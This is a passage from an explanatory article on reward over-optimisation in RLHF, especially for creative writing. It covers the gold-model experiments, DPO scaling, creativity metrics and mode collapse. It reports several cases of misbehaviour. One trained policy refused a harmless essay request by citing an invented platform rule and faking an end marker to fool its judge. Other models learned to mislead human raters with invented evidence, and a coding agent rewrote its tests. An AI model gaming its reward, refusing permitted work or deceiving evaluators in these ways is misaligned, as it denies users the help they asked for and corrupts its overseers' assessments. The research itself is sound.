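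$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A story that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a story that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality rises by half of any gain in the proxy score, so it never falls as the score increases. Gao and colleagues derive a more general version of the formula and conclude that the falling curves in their own experiments must be explained by noise with a different distribution or by something else.

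Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the shape of the error distribution matters. If errors are independent of quality and *light-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, true quality keeps rising as developers relax the KL penalty. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, the gains can disappear. Suppose that one story in 10,000 triggers a glitch that adds 100 points whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of ten stories will almost certainly have scored highest because of its quality. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will probably be a glitched story, and little better than an average one. A heavy-tailed distribution always has larger and rarer glitches to find, so under strong enough selection the expected quality returns to where it started.

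It doesn't go below that level, however, as long as the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. When Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't show whether the errors are independent of quality, and the researchers expect that they aren't.

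Quality that falls below its starting level therefore suggests that the reward model's errors depend on the response and grow in the direction training pushes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from, it will score longer answers higher in general, even when they are far longer than any that people compared and the extra length no longer helps. Each update makes the policy's answers a little longer, which moves them directly towards the lengths where the reward model is most wrong.

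*Reward tampering* differs from all of this because the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores its score. Wang and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, which includes a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass. A policy that only writes stories has no access to the reward model's weights or the record of its scores, so it can raise its reward only through the text it submits. The distinction from tampering is less clear when that text is aimed at the judge, for instance by including a note that the response has already passed review. Wang and colleagues class this as exploiting the evaluator, one step short of tampering with its surroundings, and Skalse and colleagues regard the distinction as somewhat imprecise.

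### The gold-model experiment

Collecting enough human ratings to trace the rise and fall of quality during training would be very expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters: the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

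With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

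Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. It would return to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so selection alone is unlikely to undo all its gains.

Now suppose that reinforcement learning has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The gold reward peaks at 1.79, where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 1.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. Stopping at 10 or 40 nats would lose less than 8% of the gain, but by 148 nats the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning can easily reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate,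 a run that peaked at step 200 would be back at its starting quality by about step 540.

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises it from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

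The larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however.

Gao and colleagues also compared runs with different KL penalties. A penalty allowed the policy to reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was no higher. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early. In this setting, it could help developers stop near the peak gold reward if they knew roughly where that was, but it could not raise the peak. The team warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

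KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so 10 nats represents much more optimisation with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

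The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that collecting new comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them would raise the peak. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, and the coefficients stay the same, the gold reward increases by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, four stages would add about 2.5 to the original 1.79. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expected it to fail once the stages became very short. Later work that Wang and colleagues review found that retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, with each round bringing a smaller gain than the last.

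### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now train without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Because no proxy produces scores during training, one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train on preference data without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven settings of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those written by people. The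 win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in its square root did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

When the constraint was loose, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of pushing them further and further apart.

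Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its probability equally between them achieves the lowest possible loss, but so does one that always gives response C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so probability can easily drift towards text that no comparison covered.

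Among models of the same size, the policy's quality, measured by win rate, also showed no clear relation to how accurately its implied preferences matched human ones.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues could describe how the curve depended on the size of the proxy, but they found no equally clear rule for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias of MIT proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy and developers have $M$ comparisons, its expected gain in true quality is at most

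$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. $p$ represents how useful comparisons collected on one prompt are for another.

The proof treats optimisation as choosing from a large pool of responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The reference policy's choice doesn't depend on quality, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average of a quantity can change when the new distribution has a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the old one. For a normally distributed quality, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Minimising this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which contains the same square root of KL divergence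 as the 2022 formulas.

The data limit the policy's advantage because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality is average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The policy's expected advantage is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

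Suppose that $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$. With 15,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.38 standard deviations. Doubling to 30,000 comparisons raises this limit to 3.58, and 300,000 raise it only to 4.17. These limits also suggest how far to let the policy move. With 15,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 5.7, so divergence beyond 5.7 nats cannot raise the limit on the gain. The bound alone doesn't imply that quality falls after that point. The decline happens because training keeps pushing the policy towards the proxy's errors after the useful information has run out.

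Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the gold-model design at a larger scale. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

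The results clearly rule out rapid growth with data, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explained 99.0%. When the team added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better.

The experiment also differs from training a policy to write stories. The team selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already produced, without training a policy. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. Only 8 of the 128 test prompts were for creative writing. Of the four prompts whose gold scores the team examined closely, the creative one had scores furthest from the normal distribution that the proof assumes, with a long tail of poor responses.

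### What stands in for true quality

Each of these curves uses a stand-in for true quality, so its shape is only as trustworthy as the stand-in. A gold reward model is the cheapest option, and it always gives the same response the same score, but it is also a learned reward and makes errors. For example, one test prompt in the 2022 experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy selected from ten responses, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When it selected from 30,000, it chose an explanation of how a pothole damages passing vehicles. This had a gold score of 0.55, so by that measure the policy had improved, even though "A sponge" is the correct answer.

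A curve drawn with a gold model shows how far its scores diverge from those of the reward model used in training. If both models make the same mistake, the curve shows no decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect over-optimisation caused by a mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a gold judge that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to train policies. Policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately, without reasoning, showed the familiar pattern of over-optimisation. Most reached the maximum of 9 from their own judge while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but neither they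 nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Using judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. These judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and policies trained with them also earned very high scores from the gold judge, but the responses showed that they did so by tricking it. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused, claiming that platform rules forbade essays. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented rule banning what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The gold judge still failed to detect it after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

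This is probably because the smaller judges had learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation stage, the gold score fell in the usual way. A gold model can therefore be a less useful check when the proxy resembles it more closely.

An external benchmark offers some protection because it has different prompts and often a different judge. HealthBench showed the decline in the medical rubric runs, and a benchmark also showed falling quality in one creative writing run. But a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge may be vulnerable to the same exploits. Liu and colleagues tested their Llama policy on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared its responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3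 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, so the strategy worked better on creative writing, where there is less for a judge to check.

Human experts are unlikely to give high marks to an invented refusal, but they can miss subtler faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens, using tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked people with relevant experience to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

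After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the share that were correct barely rose. On one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and its arguments were coherent enough to pass a three-minute check. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage this, and one of the reward models was trained on ordinary preference data from visitors to a public chatbot site.

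Giving evaluators more time would help, since the answer key for the reading task came from people who had worked without a time limit. However, careful reading is slow, which makes it hard to repeat at many stages of training. Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes only because the questions had right answers. There is no answer key for the creativity of a story or a lesson plan, so researchers can't count in the same way how often a polished but empty response misleads expert raters.

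## Why creativity is hard to score

Creativity has no correct answers to check against, but it does have a widely accepted definition. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, notes that the most common version in psychology requires a creative idea to be both novel and useful. For a story, useful roughly means worth reading. A page of random letters meets only the first criterion, and the pizza lesson on fractions meets only the second.

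It is hard to turn this definition into a scoring rule, as Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Suppose a marker gives up to 5 points each for novelty and value, then averages them. The random letters get 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5, and tie with a story that earns 2.5 on both. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the marks instead of adding them:

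$$C = N^{w}\,V^{1-w}$$

Here $N$ is novelty, $V$ is value and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The random letters now score 0 whatever the weight.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) uses four components that a computer can measure. The last column of the table gives a way to score well on each without being creative.

| Component | Measure | What else scores well |
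|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Average distance in meaning from other good responses to the same prompt | A response that ignores the prompt |
| Novelty | How far the spread of meanings among a response's words departs from the spread in other good responses | Words that are unusually scattered, or unusually alike |
| Surprise | How improbable another language model finds the text, given the prompt | Typing errors and random letters |
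| Quality | The score from a general-purpose reward model | Anything that reward model overrates |

The team adds the four components together, so a very surprising response can make up for poor quality.

There is also a more general argument, with four premises, that creativity is especially open to reward hacking. Raters only partly agree about what is creative, so a reward model has an unclear signal to learn from. A scorer that learned from past examples is least reliable on unusual work, and creative work tends to be unusual. Surface signs of creativity are easier to produce than creativity itself. Novelty depends on what else people have written, which a scorer that reads one story at a time can't take into account.

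### How far readers agree

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites classic psychology experiments in which expert readers largely agreed when they ranked prose and poetry, but *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement among human evaluators of creative writing as low. Both may be right, since readers agree more easily on which of two stories is better when one of them is bad.

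Fein and colleagues at Stanford used the votes of many readers instead of individual ratings. Their stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories from a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The team paired stories written for the same prompt, treated the one with more upvotes as the winner, and dropped pairs with close vote counts. Because earlier stories have longer to collect votes, the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until winners were equally likely to be shorter or longer. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

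The best reward model trained on these pairs, with 8 billion parameters, matched readers' preferences on 78% of the test pairs. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched them on 73%, and small open models on less than 61%. Accuracy depended heavily on how the pairs were filtered. Without the rule about posting times, a smaller reward model reached only 65%, despite training on many more pairs. Without the balancing for length, it reached 70% and usually scored the longer story higher.

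Upvotes are a rough measure of creativity, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, because they also reflect humour, timing and the author's reputation. The 78% may also overstate the reward model's accuracy, since the test leaves out the pairs with the closest upvote counts. Li and colleagues at Alibaba used more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters, and their reward model agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the training pairs twice, swapping the order of the stories the second time. Its choice matched the screenwriter's both times on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, compared with the quarter or so expected from random guessing.

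Another reward for creativity appears to agree with people about as well as the LitBench model. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, rewarded models for connecting distant ideas. A language model with a checklist scored each response on how many associations it made, how unusual and varied they were, and how fully it developed them. On a sample of stories, this reward had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of creativity. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the reward and the raters would put a random pair of stories in the same order with probability

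$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.78)}{\pi} \approx 0.78$$

The match with LitBench's 78% is a coincidence, but it shows that a seemingly high correlation still leaves more than a fifth of pairs in the wrong order. Three models improved by 10% to 13% on storytelling after training on this reward, but a language model supplied both the reward and the storytelling score, which Singh and colleagues warn may be circular.

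Random errors in ratings do fairly little damage, so partial agreement between raters doesn't by itself lead to reward hacking. Disagreement does more harm when it follows a pattern. For example, a strange story that half its readers love and half can't stand will lose to one that most readers mildly like, so a reward fitted to majority choices favours the safer story. Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained only on responses whose raters fully agreed on the creativity score, and they concede that this may hide real differences of opinion.

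### Stories unlike the training data

The LitBench reward model was trained on stories that people wrote, mostly between 2014 and 2022. To train a policy, it has to score stories written by a language model, so Fein and colleagues tested it on those too. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The participants preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.26 in Bradley-Terry score.

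Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that their reward model generalises to AI-written stories. It does better than chance, but even heavy optimisation against this reward would improve a policy's stories very little by readers' standards. The stories may also have been close in quality, since models often write similar ones for the same prompt.

The team's tests on five other writing benchmarks are less encouraging. The reward model's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of them, where guessing would score 50%, and 67% on the fifth. The model was trained to compare whole stories by different people, while these benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts, many of them AI-generated. However, after a few hundred updates, a policy's stories are also very different from the reward model's training data.

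None of these experiments directly tests the premise about unusual work, because an AI-written story can be conventional. A direct test would group human stories by how unusual they are and measure the reward model's accuracy on each group.

### Cheap signs of creativity

Some of the LitBench readers' preferences are easy to describe. Fein and colleagues trained a simple model on 32 automatically extracted features of the stories, and it predicted the winner in 61% of pairs. Winning stories more often gave the protagonist's inner thoughts, commented on their own storytelling or contained darkly witty dialogue. Losing stories more often had long passages of world-building. A policy can add most of these features to any story, just as it can add the approaches, questions and steps in Edu-RM's rubric to a response. The full reward model is much more accurate than 61%, so it has learned more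 than these features, but they may be the easiest part to exploit.

In 2026, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich reported that language models can mistake nonsense for literature. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with a plain text about a man who sees a surveillance camera while walking down a rainy street. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the results out of 10 for literary quality. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. One of the most extreme examples, which got a high rating, begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

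Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed that GPT called some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, the training did not fix the general weakness, since the later models still rated nonsense highly.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that people may not be so different from AI models, because almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. There is some evidence that people and models share biases. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them. Both groups favoured writing that they believed to be human.

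To settle Shevlin's point, people would have to rate Heilig's sentences too. But a judge's weakness matters more in training than in a single reading, because a policy scored on 100,000 stories will drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Shevlin himself warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation". If people share the blind spot, their ratings of the finished policy's stories won't reveal the problem.

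*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) took five famous passages by writers such as Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf and made each one worse in several ways. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rated every version out of 10 in five separate runs. Breaking up the sentence structure lowered the score by 2.8 points on average and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3, but replacing sophisticated words with common ones lowered it by only 0.41. Yet the model's reasoning often cited precise word choice as a strength of good writing.

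This seems to conflict with Heilig's result, where unusual words raised the ratings. Fancy words may raise a dull text's rating more than plain words lower a great one's, and the experiments used different models. DeepSeek R1 may also have rated the altered passages higher because it recognised the originals, since it identified the source of four out of five literary texts in a related test. Moëll had no human ratings for comparison, so readers might also care more about structure than vocabulary.

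Moëll's result suggests that a judge's explanation is a poor guide to what earned the score. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found stronger evidence. They attached false labels to pairs of responses, for instance that one author was educated and the other was not, and asked six language models to choose the better response. Swapping the labels changed how often the judges chose the first response by an average of 23 percentage points for LitBench stories and 18 for factual answers. The judges mentioned the labels in about 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

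A policy can't attach such labels to its stories from outside, so the experiment doesn't show a shortcut that training would find. But it suggests that judges rely more on irrelevant information when quality is harder to assess, and that developers who read the judges' explanations would rarely notice. Requiring a judge to give reasons may not make its choices more accurate. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%. Li and colleagues expect written reasons to give a policy better guidance, though their reward model used different data and can't be compared directly with Fein's.

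Sometimes the model exploits a feature that isn't a sign of good writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story models that began inserting stray non-English tokens when trained directly on their own verification of their output. In one story, a string of symbols appears where the name of a reporter's employer should be. A measure of repeated phrases also rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The paper's proposed alternative, which uses pairwise comparisons and a curriculum, lowered it to 7.5.

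### Why a perfect score would not produce variety

Suppose that someone built a reward model that scored every story exactly as an ideal reader would. It would still give a policy no reason to write more than one story. The policy's expected reward on prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of story $y$. This is an average of the scores, weighted by how often the policy writes each story. It is *linear* in the policy: if one policy is an even mixture of two others, its expected reward is exactly halfway between theirs.

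If a forest story and a beach story both score 3, a policy that always writes the forest story has an expected reward of 3, and so does one that alternates between them. If the forest story scores 3.1 instead, always writing it gives an expected reward of 3.1, while alternating gives 3.05. Varying the story never gives a higher expected reward than repeating the best one, and it gives a lower one whenever there is a single best story. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves more generally that, without a constraint, any distribution over the highest-scoring responses is optimal, including one that always gives the same response.

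A teacher with thirty pupils would probably rather have a mixture of forest and beach stories than thirty copies of either. No score for single stories can express that preference, because the mixture's expected reward is an average of the two stories' rewards and can't exceed both. The standard definition of creativity leads to the same problem because it requires novelty. The forest story may be novel the first time the policy writes it but not the thousandth, yet $r(x,y)$ is the same each time.

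This is a fault in what developers reward, not in the reward model, so more data or a larger reward model won't fix it. It also isn't reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the proxy reward and true quality are identical here.

The mathematics so far says only that a policy may repeat itself without losing reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training tends to make it do so. In a simplified model of training, the ratio between the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outcomes changes at the rate

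$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the outcome's score minus the current average. Suppose the policy writes the forest story 40% of the time, the beach story 20% and a dull story 40%. The first two score 1 and the dull one scores 0, so the average is 0.6 and both good stories have an advantage of 0.4. The forest story's term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the beach story's is only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The forest story pulls ahead because it was already more common, even though the two are equally good.

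Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their equation also implies that the push weakens as the dull story disappears, because the advantages of the two good stories shrink towards zero. Two stories with exactly equal scores could therefore coexist for a long time. But learned scores are rarely equal, and any lasting difference favours the higher-scoring story until it takes over.

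Experiments show the same loss of variety when the reward is simple and correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple language models with a reward that depended only on whether the output was valid. Across eight starting models, an average of 99.6% of outputs were valid after training, but entropy, a measure of variety that is zero when a model always gives the same output, fell close to zero. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent characters with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and gave every correctly formatted character a reward of 1. DPO on the model's own fresh responses reduced the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations from 24% to 9%.

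Training on a learned reward for creativity can reduce the variety of a policy's stories, and errors in the reward can add to the problem. Baldo and colleagues trained one policy whose stories nearly all contained the same word. A KL penalty counteracts the loss of variety by lowering the objective when a policy stops producing stories that the reference policy would produce, but how much variety remains depends on the strength of the penalty.

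### Rewarding variety directly

If scoring stories one at a time can't reward variety, developers can make each story's reward depend on the other stories the policy writes. Sinha and colleagues divide each response's score by the share of the sampled group that has the same outcome. Suppose six of eight rollouts are forest stories and two are beach stories, all with a score of 1. Each forest story gets 1/0.75 = 1.33, and each beach story gets 1/0.25 = 4. Updates then favour beach stories until the two kinds are equally common. In general, the policy should learn to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its score.

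On an artificial grid with several equally good targets, ordinary GRPO settled on one target and the modified version covered them all. Stories are harder because two of them almost never match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same outcome. The score's zero point also matters, and a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero. Its scores of 3 and 1 mean the same as scores of 13 and 11, but with the modified GRPO the first pair would make the better story three times as common as the other, and the second would make them almost equally common.

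Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes which responses a policy learns from. For each prompt, the policy generates a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would train on the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. DivPO instead picks the most unusual response among those near the top as the winner and the most typical among those near the bottom as the loser. With a threshold of 30% and scores from 0 to 10, the winner is the most unusual response that scores at least 7. A response can count as unusual because the policy gave it a low probability, because its words are uncommon in the pool, or because a judge finds it the most different.

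On the character task, DivPO raised the share of distinct attributes from 24% to as much as 54%, with almost no change in the score from ArmoRM, a general reward model. In another task, the models listed five words that could feature in a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 11 of the DPO model's 16 lists included "witness". The most common word in DivPO's lists, "omniscient", appeared 5 times.

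The gains were much smaller for full stories. The original Llama model used each five-word list to write a one-paragraph story, which gave 16 stories per title:

| Source of the five words | Different words used | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
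| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

At the 30% threshold, the stories used 15% more distinct words than DPO's, but their quality score was slightly below the original model's. No setting in the table beats the original model on both measures. The quality score also came from ArmoRM, the reward model used to select the training pairs, so the experiment has no independent check on quality. If a reward model overrates nonsense, as Heilig's GPT models did, choosing the rarest high-scoring response could select even more of it, because nonsense is rare.

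Ismayilzada and colleagues reward several aspects of creativity at once. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, with human ratings, and drew 42,058 training pairs from the English ones. The response that people rated more creative is the winner. The method then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair, $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$, by a weighted sum of the winner's scores:

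$$(\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma)\;\ell_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and the $\lambda$s are their weights. The policy learns more from winners that are diverse or surprising. A page of random letters would have to win a human comparison before its surprise score could count, which limits the damage from adding the components together.

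The diversity score compares a winning response with other people's responses, which stay fixed during training, so it doesn't fall if the policy starts giving the same unusual answer every time. DivPO can respond to this repetition when it draws a new pool of responses from the current policy at each step. On the character task, this version produced more variety than one with a fixed pool.

The trained models scored higher than GPT-4o and ordinary DPO on most measures of novelty, diversity and surprise, partly because the same formulas had weighted their training. In a blind test, people compared the models' sentence completions for creativity, and the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines. The test used four prompts and had only 320 comparisons across 20 pairings of models, about 16 per pairing.

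Adding the quality score to training made responses better by that measure but less novel, diverse and surprising. On NoveltyBench, an external benchmark, the models scored high for novelty, but a model trained only to imitate good responses scored higher for quality. The researchers also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. This may be partly because the data included tests of malevolent creativity.

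## What models learn from rewards for writing and personality

The LitBench reward model matches readers' choices on 78% of story pairs, but that accuracy doesn't show what a policy trained on its scores will learn. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues at the health company Sword Health trained a policy on this reward model and tested the policy's stories on a separate benchmark during training. They ran a parallel experiment with a model that counsels patients.

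### One word in almost every story

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available 35-billion-parameter model that its developers had already post-trained. It trained for 200 steps on LitBench prompts, with the LitBench score as its only reward.

Baldo and colleagues estimated true quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing. The policy writes 96 stories, three for each of 32 prompts, and another language model, GLM 5.2, rates every story on 22 criteria, nine of which describe faults. The ratings are averaged into a score out of 100. This score peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 by step 200, while the LitBench score kept rising. If the benchmark is a fair estimate of true quality, the run meets the definition of over-optimisation.

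The stories also became more alike. When the policy was given 971 prompts it had not trained on, almost every story it wrote by the end of training contained the word "galactic". A single story about a galactic empire may be good, and a reward that scores each story separately can't penalise repetition across stories. Nobody has tested why the word spread. Members of the Reddit forum behind LitBench may have tended to upvote stories with cosmic stakes, or a few early stories containing the word may have scored well for other reasons, with training then reinforcing the word too.

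EQ-Bench also scores stories one at a time. A policy could use "galactic" in all 96 stories without losing any points for the repetition, so the fall of 4.1 points must come from faults within individual stories. The loss of variety across stories is a separate problem that the benchmark doesn't measure.

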